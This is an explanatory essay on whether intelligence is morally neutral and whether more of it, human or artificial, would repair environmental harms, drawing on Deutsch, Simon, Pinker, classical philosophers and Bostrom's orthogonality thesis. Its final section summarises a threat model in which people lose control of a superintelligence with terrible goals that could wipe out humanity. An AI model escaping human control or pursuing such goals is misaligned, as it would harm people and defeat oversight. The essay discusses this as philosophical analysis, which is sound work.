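# Is intelligence morally neutral, and would more of it solve the environmental problems technology has caused?

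## What the argument says

The moral neutrality of intelligence is the view that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself and takes its moral value from the goals it serves. People often combine this view with the hope that cleverer inventions will repair the damage earlier ones have done to the air, the water and the climate. The two ideas are so compatible that people can easily miss that they are separate claims.

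The usual example is the car. Cars burn fuel and pollute the air, which a critic takes as evidence that human ingenuity does harm. The defender replies that the pollution results from too little intelligence. Engineers knew how to build an engine but not a clean one, so travellers face a tradeoff between travel and clean air. Engineers who knew more would remove that tradeoff by designing a vehicle that doesn't pollute.

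Many people believe something like this. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 48% of 1,068 American adults surveyed in April 2026 agreed that new technologies can solve global warming without individuals having to change their lives much, and 52% disagreed. Earth4All's *Global Commons Survey 2024* (2024) put a similar statement about environmental problems in general to 22,000 people in 22 countries. Agreement averaged 39% across the G20 countries in the sample and ranged from 57% in India to 15% in Japan. Only 38% of Americans agreed in that survey, but another 29% neither agreed nor disagreed, an answer the Yale figures don't include. Faith in artificial intelligence looks weaker. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found Americans nearly twice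 as likely to expect AI to hurt the environment as to help it.

### Pollution as a failure of intelligence

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, debated this question in 2009. Some had blamed intelligence for many of the world's troubles. A defender of intelligence asked whether those troubles would go away if everybody had a lobotomy. He saw intelligence as a tool for predicting the future from information about the past, and he blamed its bad results on the practices surrounding it. An opponent offered the Cuban missile crisis and pollution as counterexamples.

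The defender made the same argument about pollution as about cars. He granted that intelligence let people build machines that pollute and see that they could save money by polluting, but he said more intelligence would show them what they were giving up in exchange. He thought the choice between some money and the ruin of the world was easy, and that anyone who kept polluting for the money was showing greed or insanity. The opponent replied that, by this account, intelligence keeps producing new problems, and the defender was simply betting that solutions would stay ahead of them. He said better prediction was necessary for saving the world but not sufficient, since perfectly rational and perfectly selfish people could still doom the planet.

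Much of this argument depends on the word "greed". If intelligence is prediction, a greedy polluter may have plenty of it. The defender could call him unintelligent only by adding a view about what he ought to want, which is not part of prediction. The opponent had made a similar point, suggesting that the defender's definition left out a kind of moral intelligence, and the defender conceded that moral intelligence might be better treated separately.

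The second weakness of his sum is that it sets the whole cost against the whole benefit, as if one person received both. Suppose a factory owner saves $100,000 a year by venting fumes that cost each of 1,000 households, his own included, $300. The town loses $300,000 so that the owner can save $100,000, but only $300 of the loss falls on him. The rest is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. An owner who cares only about his own income will vent the fumes with more confidence if he can forecast them exactly. A thousand owners in the same position have a collective action problem, in which each does better by not contributing to clean air, though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

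It therefore matters which sense of "intelligence" the argument uses. In the instrumental sense, intelligence is the ability to predict what actions will lead to and to choose those that serve a goal, whatever it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word in roughly this way, to mean skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a definition broad enough for machines, equates it with the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and leaves the goals unspecified. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions and reaches a view close to the forum defender's. But Chen argues that prediction alone does not explain how a forecast turns into behaviour or benefit, so intelligence must also include the ability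 to gain from one's predictions, which the factory owner clearly has.

A final goal is something wanted for its own sake. Comfort or the welfare of one's children may be a final goal, but money is usually wanted as a means to something else. The instrumental definition separates a person's final goals from the skill with which that person pursues them. Bostrom takes this separation furthest in his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

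People use the word "intelligence" more loosely in everyday speech. *Universal Intelligence* collects older definitions, one of which equates intelligence with judgement or "good sense", and most people would hesitate to say that someone who poisons a town for money has good sense. If a defender of the argument uses the word that way, pollution does show a lack of intelligence, more or less by definition. But "more intelligence" then means better forecasts and better values, and the defender has to explain where the better values would come from, because the laboratories and schools that improve forecasts will not necessarily improve values.

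### Three claims in one

The car argument combines three claims that people can hold separately. The neutrality claim is that intelligence has no moral value apart from the goals it serves. The net-benefit claim is that more intelligence does more good than harm. The repair claim is that more intelligence will undo the harms that intelligence made possible.

The neutrality claim does not imply the other two, as skill at picking locks shows. The skill is neutral in the relevant sense because it serves a burglar as well as a householder who has lost her keys. Whether a town gains when everybody's skill doubles depends on how many burglars live there and how much they take. And no improvement in lock-picking, however great, guarantees that the stolen goods will come back. Calling intelligence "only a tool" therefore does not show that the world needs more of it. If anything, it is a reason to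 doubt that more would help, because a tool that serves any goal will also serve the goals of polluters.

The net-benefit claim requires weighing goods against harms. The forum defender's question about lobotomies supports the claim, because without intelligence there would be no pollution but also no medicine or music, and few people would accept that exchange. One member argued for it as devil's advocate, writing that a universal lobotomy would rid the world of nuclear weapons, surveillance states and dangerous new technologies, and so improve the odds that the species survives the century. His reply has some merit, because a long record of benefits does not settle the question if a small chance of catastrophe weighs heavily enough. But the lobotomy is a poor test, since the practical choice is between the intelligence people have now and somewhat more of it.

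A person can also accept the net-benefit claim and reject the repair claim. For example, many drivers think cars have done more good than harm, even counting the exhaust fumes, but expect the fumes to continue.

Scholars make similar claims, usually with more care. An essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, quotes Bostrom and Anders Sandberg as writing that a society would find it easier to solve its pressing problems if its people were "smarter, wiser, or more creative". Their claim is comparative, so it could be true even if problems still went unsolved or arrived faster than before. Unlike the car argument, it also lists wisdom separately from smartness. The physicist David Deutsch goes much further with his principle of optimism, which holds that all evils are due to insufficient knowledge.

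### "Can", "will" and "in time"

The repair claim comes in several strengths, and speakers shift between them. Within a few lines, a later LessWrong post, *What are examples of problems that were caused by intelligence*, moves from what more intelligence could solve to what people will use it to solve. Its author had been thinking about AI safety and suspected that the field was too cautious, like a parent who forbids a child to play for fear of a scratched knee. The post claims that more intelligence has solved, or could solve, most of the problems that intelligence has created so far. It asks for counterexamples, but only problems that more intelligence *could not* solve, which excludes any that people have left alone for economic reasons. Its own example is carbon emissions, which intelligence caused and which people will "almost-certainly" use intelligence to solve.

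Readers questioned the word "solve". One asked whether it counts as a solution when people replace a harmful technology with a cleaner one that does the same job, and whether it counts when no substitute exists and people give the technology up because they have learned how bad it is. A clean car removes the tradeoff between travel and clean air, while people who drive less still face that tradeoff and choose cleaner air over some of their travel. That choice may owe as much to restraint as to cleverness. Neither change cleans up what the old cars have already emitted.

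The same reader asked when anyone could ever say that intelligence cannot solve a problem, since a solution might always turn up later. This is a serious difficulty for the "can" version. No unsolved problem can refute it, however long the problem lasts, so it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to build a road or a power station today. The reader's best candidate for a counterexample was people who use their intelligence to gain at others' expense and do more harm than good overall. The post's author agreed that many problems were far from solved, but said the question had been whether any lacked a path to a solution. By then the discussion no longer dealt with the post's forecast about carbon.

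Surveys show a similar gap between what people think technology can do and what they expect it to do. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who see at least some harm from climate change how likely it is that, 30 years from now, new technology will address most of the problems climate change causes. Only 5% answered "extremely likely" and 15% "very likely", while 44% chose "somewhat likely" and 35% thought it not too likely or not at all likely. Half thought it extremely or very likely that major changes to everyday life would be needed. Among all the adults surveyed, 25% expected the world's countries to do enough together to avoid the worst impacts. These numbers are low compared with the 48% who told the Yale researchers that technology *can* solve global warming, but the comparison is rough. Pew put the technology question to a more worried group, and some people who answered "somewhat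 likely" might have chosen "agree" if Pew had offered only two answers. A survey from 2000, published by ARK (2000), a social research centre in Northern Ireland, found similar doubt. In that survey, 22% agreed that modern science *will* solve environmental problems with little change to people's way of life, and 45% disagreed.

Timing makes the claim stronger again. Irreversible harm is damage that later knowledge cannot undo, or cannot undo in time to matter. A clean engine cannot help someone whom the old fumes have already killed. Many people who trust technology also believe that such harm is near. In Earth4All's survey, 86% of Kenyan respondents agreed that the Earth is close to environmental "tipping points", beyond which forests or glaciers may change suddenly or become harder to stabilise. In the same sample, 56% agreed that new technologies can solve environmental problems without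 big changes in people's lives. The figures total 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but anyone who holds both and expects a good outcome is relying on the solution to arrive before the tipping point.

### What a repair requires

For more intelligence to repair a harm, four things have to happen.

1. Someone finds a solution. An engineer designs a vehicle that does the old one's work with less damage, or a way to remove the damage afterwards.
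2. Someone has a reason to use it. The clean car is cheaper, or the law demands it, or the buyer cares about the neighbours' lungs.
3. People use it widely. A handful of clean cars among a million old ones leaves the air much as it was.
4. Total harm falls. If new cars emit half as much per kilometre and people drive three times as far, emissions rise by half. Any damage from making and powering the new cars also belongs in the total.

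Discovering a solution is enough to show that people can solve an environmental problem, but they will solve it only if all four steps happen, and in time only if that is before the harm becomes irreversible. Intelligence in the instrumental sense helps most obviously with discovery. It helps with the motive for using a solution only where somebody already wants clean air or finds a way to make it profitable. An optimist can fairly answer that taxes, emission standards and courts are also inventions, and that cleverer people would design better ones, but lawmakers would still have to want to adopt them.

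The later steps can matter a great deal. If an optimist gives each step an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Inventors can try more than once, and three independent attempts with the same odds would have about a 79% chance of at least one success. But the attempts have to be independent. If the first clean engine failed because car buyers had no reason to pay for it, the second and third will probably fail for the same reason, and more ingenuity will not raise the odds by much. Evidence for the repair claim, whether from transport or artificial intelligence, therefore has to cover all four steps, and a working prototype covers only the first.

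## The optimistic view: harms are solved by more knowledge

The most ambitious argument that more knowledge can repair these harms is the principle of optimism proposed by David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for his work on quantum computation. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a text from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he first uses the idea to explain failure. When people try to improve something and fail, he writes, the reason is always that "we did not know enough, in time". He claims that only ignorance and the laws of physics can stop them, though he doesn't promise that they will succeed.

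### Forbidden or achievable

The argument begins with the claim that if no law of nature forbids a physical change, the only obstacle to it is that people don't know how to make it. The change could be curing a sick person or turning smog into clean air. Travel faster than light is excluded because the laws of nature forbid it.

Deutsch defends this step earlier in the book. If people could never bring about a certain change, whatever they knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and laws of nature explain such regularities. Any change is therefore either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Deutsch calls this a "momentous dichotomy", as Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* notes. According to Quillette's *The Unconstrained Vision of David Deutsch* (2019), he has proposed rewriting physics around it, so that the laws would state which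 transformations are possible.

Deutsch answers the objection that people often know what to do but can't afford it by treating wealth as a kind of ability, the range of physical changes a person or society can bring about. In a TEDGlobal talk, Deutsch (2005) gave the extreme example of a cube of intergalactic space as big as the solar system, which looks empty but holds a million tons of matter, mostly hydrogen. Colonists who knew enough could turn that hydrogen into a space station and get their power from the same process. If people with enough knowledge could make a home there, he reasoned, they could also make one on a "polluted or messed-up Earth".

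In the careful version of the claim, Deutsch writes that for any evil, either the laws of physics forbid removing it in the time and with the resources available, or there is a way to do it. So the principle does not imply that a town with one week and few tools can clean its air. It is also compatible with irreversible harm. Deutsch claims that every disease has a possible cure, but he makes an exception for some brain damage, which destroys the knowledge that made up the patient's personality, because no doctor can restore that knowledge. The same reasoning seems to apply to a species that dies out before anyone has recorded its genes.

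Deutsch also needs the premise that no limit set by the laws of physics is necessarily an evil. People cannot prophesy, for example, but they can make progress without prophecy. He mostly assumes this premise rather than proving it. If physics made it impossible to feed eight billion people without ruining the climate, the resulting evil would not be due to ignorance. Nobody has shown that it does, and the optimist's case looks strong here.

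### Problems that never run out

Deutsch argues that knowledge will always be infinitely far from complete, so new problems are certain to appear. He ended his 2005 talk by asking the audience to carve "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble" on stone tablets. He distinguishes this view from blind optimism, by which he means acting as if one knew that nothing bad would happen. Most species and civilisations that ever existed are gone, and he thinks ours will survive only if it creates the knowledge it needs in time.

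Deutsch illustrates the attitude with an old story. A prisoner sentenced to death wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he agreed to this, he answers that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, or persuade the king to repeal the law he broke.

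Each of these is unlikely, but the prisoner needs only one to work. With ten ways out, each with an independent 10% chance, he would have about a 65% chance of surviving. He is better off than an inventor who keeps offering clean engines to buyers who won't pay for them, because the prisoner's plans would fail for different reasons. Deutsch distrusts such calculations, since nobody can estimate the probability of an idea that no one has had yet. He argues that the prisoner should not plan as if the idea will never come.

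In the 2005 talk, Deutsch applied his principle to global warming. Speaking as a layman who accepted the prevailing science, he said it was already too late to avoid a disaster. He said the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only postpone the problem a little. He wanted more work on lowering the temperature or living with a higher one, and mentioned swarms of mirrors in space and ways of getting sea organisms to absorb more carbon. He later ranked the possible responses in an interview with the science writer John Horgan, reported in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. He put geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) first, protecting people from the effects second, and cutting carbon dioxide third.

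His main reason is that no precaution can prevent a harm nobody foresees, so people must be good at repairing harm. That is hard to dispute, but it only partly supports the ranking, because scientists had foreseen warming well before 2005. Mirrors would also leave the carbon dioxide in the air, where it would keep making the sea more acidic.

The talk is weakest on harms that people already know about. Deutsch said "there isn't going to be much argument" when people know of a coming disaster and of a way to avoid it that costs less than the disaster. But the factory owner in the earlier example and his neighbours would have a lot to argue about, because he would pay for the cleaner air and they would get nearly all the benefit.

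### Simon's bet

Deutsch's argument doesn't explain how a solution would come into use, but the economist Julian Simon's does. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that human ingenuity is the most important resource because people use it to find more of everything else. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises. People can then profit by finding new deposits, using less of the metal or discovering a substitute, and their efforts bring the price back down.

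The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources and drive prices up. In 1980 Simon challenged him to bet on it and let him choose the materials. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men put $200 on each. The loser would pay the change in the metals' value between September 1980 and September 1990, adjusted for inflation. All five metals had become cheaper by 1990, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a cheque for $576.

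The timing of the bet helped Simon. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the Our World in Data analysis, reran the bet for each metal in every decade since 1900 and found that each man would have won about half the time. Even *Luck or Insight*, published by Simon's admirers at HumanProgress, describes a study by Kiel and colleagues in which Ehrlich would have won 61% of 98 overlapping ten-year periods between 1910 and 2007, and 59% of the 25-year periods. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, calculates that Simon would have won the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

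Ritchie still leans towards Simon. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, at prices that have not changed much. This is good evidence that ingenuity can keep up with the demand for metals.

The case of metals is much weaker evidence about pollution, because metals have owners who can charge for them. Nobody owns the air over a town, so no price rises as the air gets dirtier, and anyone who invents a way to clean it may find no customers. Simon's mechanism would work on smoke only if a government first charged for it, limited it or gave neighbours a right to compensation.

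### Pinker on the environment

In *The Environment*, a chapter of his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) extends the optimists' case to pollution. He agrees with Deutsch that environmental problems are solvable "given the right knowledge". Like Simon, he argues that people need ways to grow food, travel and light their homes, rather than any particular resource, and that when one way stops working they can think of another. He also argues that a poor country will put up with smog to get electricity, but that once its people can afford both electricity and clean air, they will pay for clean air. Economists call the resulting rise and fall of pollution the environmental Kuznets curve.

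His figures are encouraging. Between 1970 and 2015, Americans cut their emissions of five air pollutants by almost two-thirds, although the population grew by more than 40% and drove twice as many miles. Oil spills from tankers fell from more than a hundred in 1973 to five in 2016, even though tankers carried more oil.

Pinker credits the people who argued, campaigned, passed laws and signed treaties, as well as inventors. His American figures start in 1970, the year the United States set up its Environmental Protection Agency. He concedes that some pollution is unavoidable, because people who create order in their homes must create disorder somewhere else. He also concedes that carbon emissions are a collective action problem, which is why he wants governments to put a price on carbon. When he wrote, global emissions had levelled off at around 36 billion tons a year, and he thought the world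 might have reached "Peak Carbon", but emissions have since set new records.

Nuclear power is an awkward case for Pinker's thesis. He regards it as the most abundant carbon-free energy source that can be scaled up, and he cites an estimate that coal kills 387 times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Yet the United States and Germany were closing reactors when he wrote. He blames public fear and heavy regulation, and points out that France, Sweden and South Korea built standardized reactors by the dozen and got cheap power from them. If he is right, engineers had a solution for decades and several rich countries chose not to use it. He hopes for new reactors cheap enough that countries would adopt them without much political effort.

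### More intelligence, more cheaply

Supporters of artificial intelligence make a similar case for machine intelligence. In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to large audiences online, argues that people are better off with more intelligence in the world. Human intelligence is expensive, he says, because it takes years of food and schooling to produce a doctor or a good tutor, and AI could make such expertise cheap for everyone. He expects AI to play a significant role in dealing with climate change. He concedes that people can use intelligence for "nefarious purposes" and that it "isn't the only thing", since societies must also decide how to share the wealth and what to do about jobs.

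Ng defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make good decisions. If he means decisions that are good for everybody, he has made intelligence morally good by definition. If he means decisions that are good for the person making them, the factory owner already has the intelligence Ng wants more of.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm a16z, cites research that found more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, from school and income to health and settling conflicts. He also credits human intelligence with science, medicine and modern living standards. He expects AI to add to that intelligence, and so to improve all these things and find "ways to solve climate change."

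Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, often the same ones that did great good. The critic Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on the essay, complains that Andreessen lists the successes of intelligence and leaves out the failures. Another problem is that most of the research Andreessen cites is about how intelligence benefits the person who has it. The owner of a profitable, polluting factory would count as a success by that standard, since he has a high income and perhaps excellent health.

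Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would become commonplace, given nearly limitless intelligence and abundant energy. He conceded that this would happen gradually and that the new age would have downsides, especially for some workers.

### Answers people had missed

These promises are harder to dismiss now that machines can do more than repeat what people already know. In 2026, AI systems, some working with mathematicians, solved dozens of open problems in a few months. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls them superhuman at this work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

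Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results on open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of them solve the problem fully and another 27% solve special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% are counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general statement. Most of the others are general proofs, so the models did far more than search for exceptions.

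One reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) fits Deutsch's argument especially well. The mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He and his colleagues had already published the technique, but nobody had used it to solve those problems. The solutions were possible all along, and people lacked only the knowledge of how to put them together.

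Mathematics is a favourable test, however, and even there OpenAI's model got results on only about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it was given. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he knows of no direct practical implications of the 372 results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful if mathematicians came to understand them, and he allows that AI models might understand them instead.

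A theorem also needs very little cooperation. As djbinder observes, it stays proven once someone proves it. Nobody has to buy it, and no company loses money if it is true. A cleaner power station, however, has to compete with dirtier ones, and a country that cuts its emissions this year can raise them again next year.

### Could any failure count against the principle?

If Deutsch's premises are right, people with enough knowledge could remove any evil that the laws of physics allow them to remove. It does not follow that anyone will acquire that knowledge in time or use it.

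Deutsch's admirers argue that when people fail to act on a problem, knowledge is missing there too. The Wolf Report, a newsletter, argues that campaigners can't get people to act because they don't know how to convince them. It adds that people can learn, since most once blamed angry gods for the weather and few now do, and that a better understanding of how they change their minds would help them learn faster. Deutsch's story of the prisoner who might persuade the king suggests the same answer, as does his view that institutions contain knowledge, above all of how to detect and correct errors. In Deutsch and Rees (2015), *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, a debate between the two, the astrophysicist Martin Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Deutsch could give him much the same answer, because he sees bad politics as another problem that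 people don't yet know how to solve.

This reply makes the principle very hard to refute, because a defender can describe any failure as a lack of knowledge. If engineers can't build a clean engine, they lack knowledge. If they build one and nobody buys it, the sellers or the lawmakers lack knowledge. If a polluter fully understands the damage and doesn't care, either he lacks moral knowledge or his neighbours don't know how to stop him.

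Fallible Pieces considers the objection that Deutsch's principle is a tautology, that people who know how to solve a problem know how to solve it. It replies that he is making a real claim, that the only barriers are the laws of physics. This is a fair defence, and Deutsch himself says the principle would be empty if the creation of knowledge had fundamental limits, and false if objective progress were impossible in some field, such as morality. But these are philosophical questions, which measurements of air pollution can't settle.

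This is compatible with Deutsch's view, which is a philosophical principle, not a forecast about carbon. He also thinks the principle is useful. In *What Are You Optimistic About?*, Deutsch (2007) argues that how people explain failure helps determine whether they succeed, and someone who blames a missing solution has a reason to keep looking for it. The principle becomes a problem when other people use it to predict that a particular harm will go away, or to justify causing that harm.

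His "knowledge" also covers much more than "intelligence" does in the car argument. It includes knowing what is right, how to persuade people and how to design a government. A machine better at forecasting or proving theorems may add little to that kind of knowledge.

Knowledge of persuasion is also available to everyone. Pinker describes a political campaign, heavily funded by fossil fuel interests, to deny that greenhouse gases warm the planet. If researchers learn more about how people change their minds, the campaign's organisers can use that research too. A follower of Deutsch could answer that true explanations have an advantage wherever people are free to criticise. Pinker does report that scientists have refuted all the major objections to the case for man-made warming, but emissions continued while they did so.

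An optimist can make a testable claim, as Simon did, by naming the harm and the date and agreeing beforehand on what result would prove the claim wrong.

### Progress that takes effort

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism that when one version of a technology causes a problem, the next version often fixes it, but not automatically. The ozone layer is recovering, he wrote, because governments agreed to protect it under the Montreal Protocol. He also wrote that solar panels improved so much because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research.

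In the solar case, people wanted a cleaner source of power before engineers had a good one, and their concern helped produce it. Motives can therefore affect what people discover as well as how they use it. Voters who believe clean power is coming anyway have less reason to pay for research or support a treaty, and without their support it may come late or not at all. All of Buterin's examples are successes, so we can't tell from them how often people make the effort.

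## Whether intelligence has a moral direction of its own

Suppose a brilliant engineer designs an engine that costs $500 less to build than its rivals and emits twice as much soot. She correctly forecasts its effects, including about 200 early deaths a year in the city where people will drive it. The law allows the engine, her employer will pay her a large bonus, and she lives upwind, so she goes ahead with it.

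If intelligence is morally neutral, the fault lies in what she wants, not in her intelligence. Other philosophers have thought that a person who fully understood what she was doing would refuse to build the engine. If they are right, the optimist's case becomes much stronger, because more intelligence would give people both the means and the motive to repair harms.

### Socrates and the art of measurement

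In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether knowledge governs a person or whether passion, pleasure and fear can drag it about like a slave. He says most people take the second view and believe that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them.

Socrates argues that it is absurd to say a man does evil because pleasure overcomes him. He gets the others to agree that pleasure is good and pain is bad. People call drunkenness bad only because it later brings disease and poverty, and they call painful medical treatment good because it later brings health. But if pleasure is the good, the claim becomes that the man does evil because the good overcomes him. That can only mean that he has accepted a large evil in exchange for a small good. Nobody who saw both sizes correctly would do that, so he must have measured them wrongly. Near pleasures look bigger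 than distant pains, just as near objects look bigger than distant ones, and an "art of measurement" would correct the mistake. Socrates concludes that "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil".

The LessWrong defender of intelligence made a similar argument when he said it was easy to choose between some money and the ruin of the world. The argument works well for an engineer who will breathe her own soot. If the soot will give her lung disease at sixty, she has probably overvalued the bonus because it comes sooner, and a better sense of proportion might stop her.

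But the engineer in the example lives upwind, and strangers suffer nearly all the pain. Socrates' examples mostly concern pleasures and pains in the agent's own life, and he even lists wealth and "dominion over others" among the goods that can justify painful things such as military service. To show that she is mistaken, he needs the further claim that harming other people is bad for the person who does it. Plato has him defend it elsewhere, notably in the *Gorgias*. But it is a claim about what makes a life good, and she could not discover it by forecasting soot more accurately.

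### Aristotle on cleverness

Aristotle thought Socrates' view plainly contradicted the observed facts. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves, from practical wisdom. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but it also requires a good goal, which Aristotle thinks comes from moral virtue. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

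His reason is that a person deciding what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and only a good person sees that premise clearly, because wickedness distorts people's view of it. On this account, the engineer reasons well from a terrible premise, that her bonus is worth more than 200 lives a year. If she became cleverer, she would act on the same premise more effectively.

Aristotle does, however, think that goodness requires intelligence. He compares people who are naturally brave or just, but lack reason, to a strong body that stumbles badly because it can't see. A kind engineer who can't predict soot may build an engine just as deadly. Aristotle therefore thinks Socrates was wrong to treat every virtue as a form of practical wisdom, but right that every virtue requires it. An optimist can fairly take some comfort from this, since it makes intelligence necessary for acting well.

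### Hume and Kant

David Hume went further than Aristotle in separating thought from motive. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act. Reasoning tells people which causes have which effects, but this knowledge doesn't change what they do if they care about neither the cause nor the effect. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would not motivate him. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions", almost the reverse of what Socrates hoped.

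Hume also argues that a desire cannot be true or false, because it doesn't represent anything. He would call a desire unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve their end. Someone who makes neither mistake, he writes, could prefer "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger without being unreasonable. He isn't endorsing that preference, only arguing that whatever is wrong with it is not an error of reasoning. He adds that people can even prefer what they admit is their own lesser good, which Socrates had thought impossible.

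The engineer already knows about the deaths, so she has no false belief to correct. If she believed that soot was harmless, a better scientist could correct her, and she might change the design at once. Hume gives the example of a man who wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent and stops wanting it when he learns that it doesn't.

Hume also explains why people credit intelligence with good behaviour. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When a second engineer studies the same forecast and drops the project, her colleagues may say that she was intelligent enough to see where it led. Hume would say that she dropped it because she cared about the people downwind, and that she used her intelligence to foresee what would happen to them.

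Immanuel Kant begins *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, usually known as the *Groundwork*, by claiming that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Intelligence, wit and judgement are good and desirable in many respects, he writes, but they can become "extremely bad and mischievous" when the will that uses them is bad. He makes a similar point about self-control and calm deliberation, arguing that coolness makes a villain more dangerous and also more abominable. Kant would probably think worse of the engineer for doing the forecast so carefully.

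Kant believes that reason has a moral direction even if talent has none, although these lines make him sound like a neutralist. He grounds morality in pure reason and thinks its laws bind every rational being, whatever that being wants. To test a plan, people should ask whether they could will that everyone act on the same principle. The engineer would have to will that everyone do deadly harm to strangers whenever they gained by it, and she would then be one of those strangers. Kant says she needs no "far-reaching penetration" to apply this test, so an apprentice could apply it as well as she can.

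### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom extends the separation of skill from motive to every possible mind. His orthogonality thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. He then restates the thesis with more hedges, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal".

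The hedge "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combination is logically possible, though Bostrom says it might not be easy to build a very intelligent machine with a goal of one's choosing.

The thesis is also about what is possible, though people often read it as a claim about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that almost any motive can accompany high intelligence from the much stronger claim that all such combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom's wording supports only the weaker claim. The engineer would be an example of great skill combined with indifference to strangers, but she could exist even if nearly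 every other brilliant engineer were kind.

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers use "rationality" to include having sensible desires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. Someone can think it equally irrational to ignore pain on the other side of town and still accept that the engineer is intelligent.

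The thesis does not depend on Hume either. Even if some moral beliefs can move people by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if there were objective moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, because full understanding might require some ability other than skill at prediction and planning.

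### Does a better reasoner reason better about morality?

The modern version of Socrates' hope begins from the observation that clever people tend to be good at many kinds of thinking. Someone who is better at reasoning and learning in general should, other things being equal, also be better at moral reasoning and moral learning. Leonard Dung presents this argument, but rejects it, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary of his 2024 article. In support of the argument, he cites Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, suspect that many people tacitly assume something similar about machines.

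The example of the scientists is weaker than it looks. Many of those who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under a 1933 law, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose the regime. Also, Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically.

Müller and Cannon (2021) make a better argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which examines a well-known case for thinking that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The first premise of that case is that people may build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, and lose control of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that the machine might have terrible goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires general intelligence, the kind people have, but much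 more of it. The second requires instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

They illustrate the difference with an adult playing chess against a child. A chess program looks for the best move, but the adult can step back, decide that the point of the game is for both players to enjoy it, and let the child win. People with general intelligence can step back from a task in this way and ask what matters.

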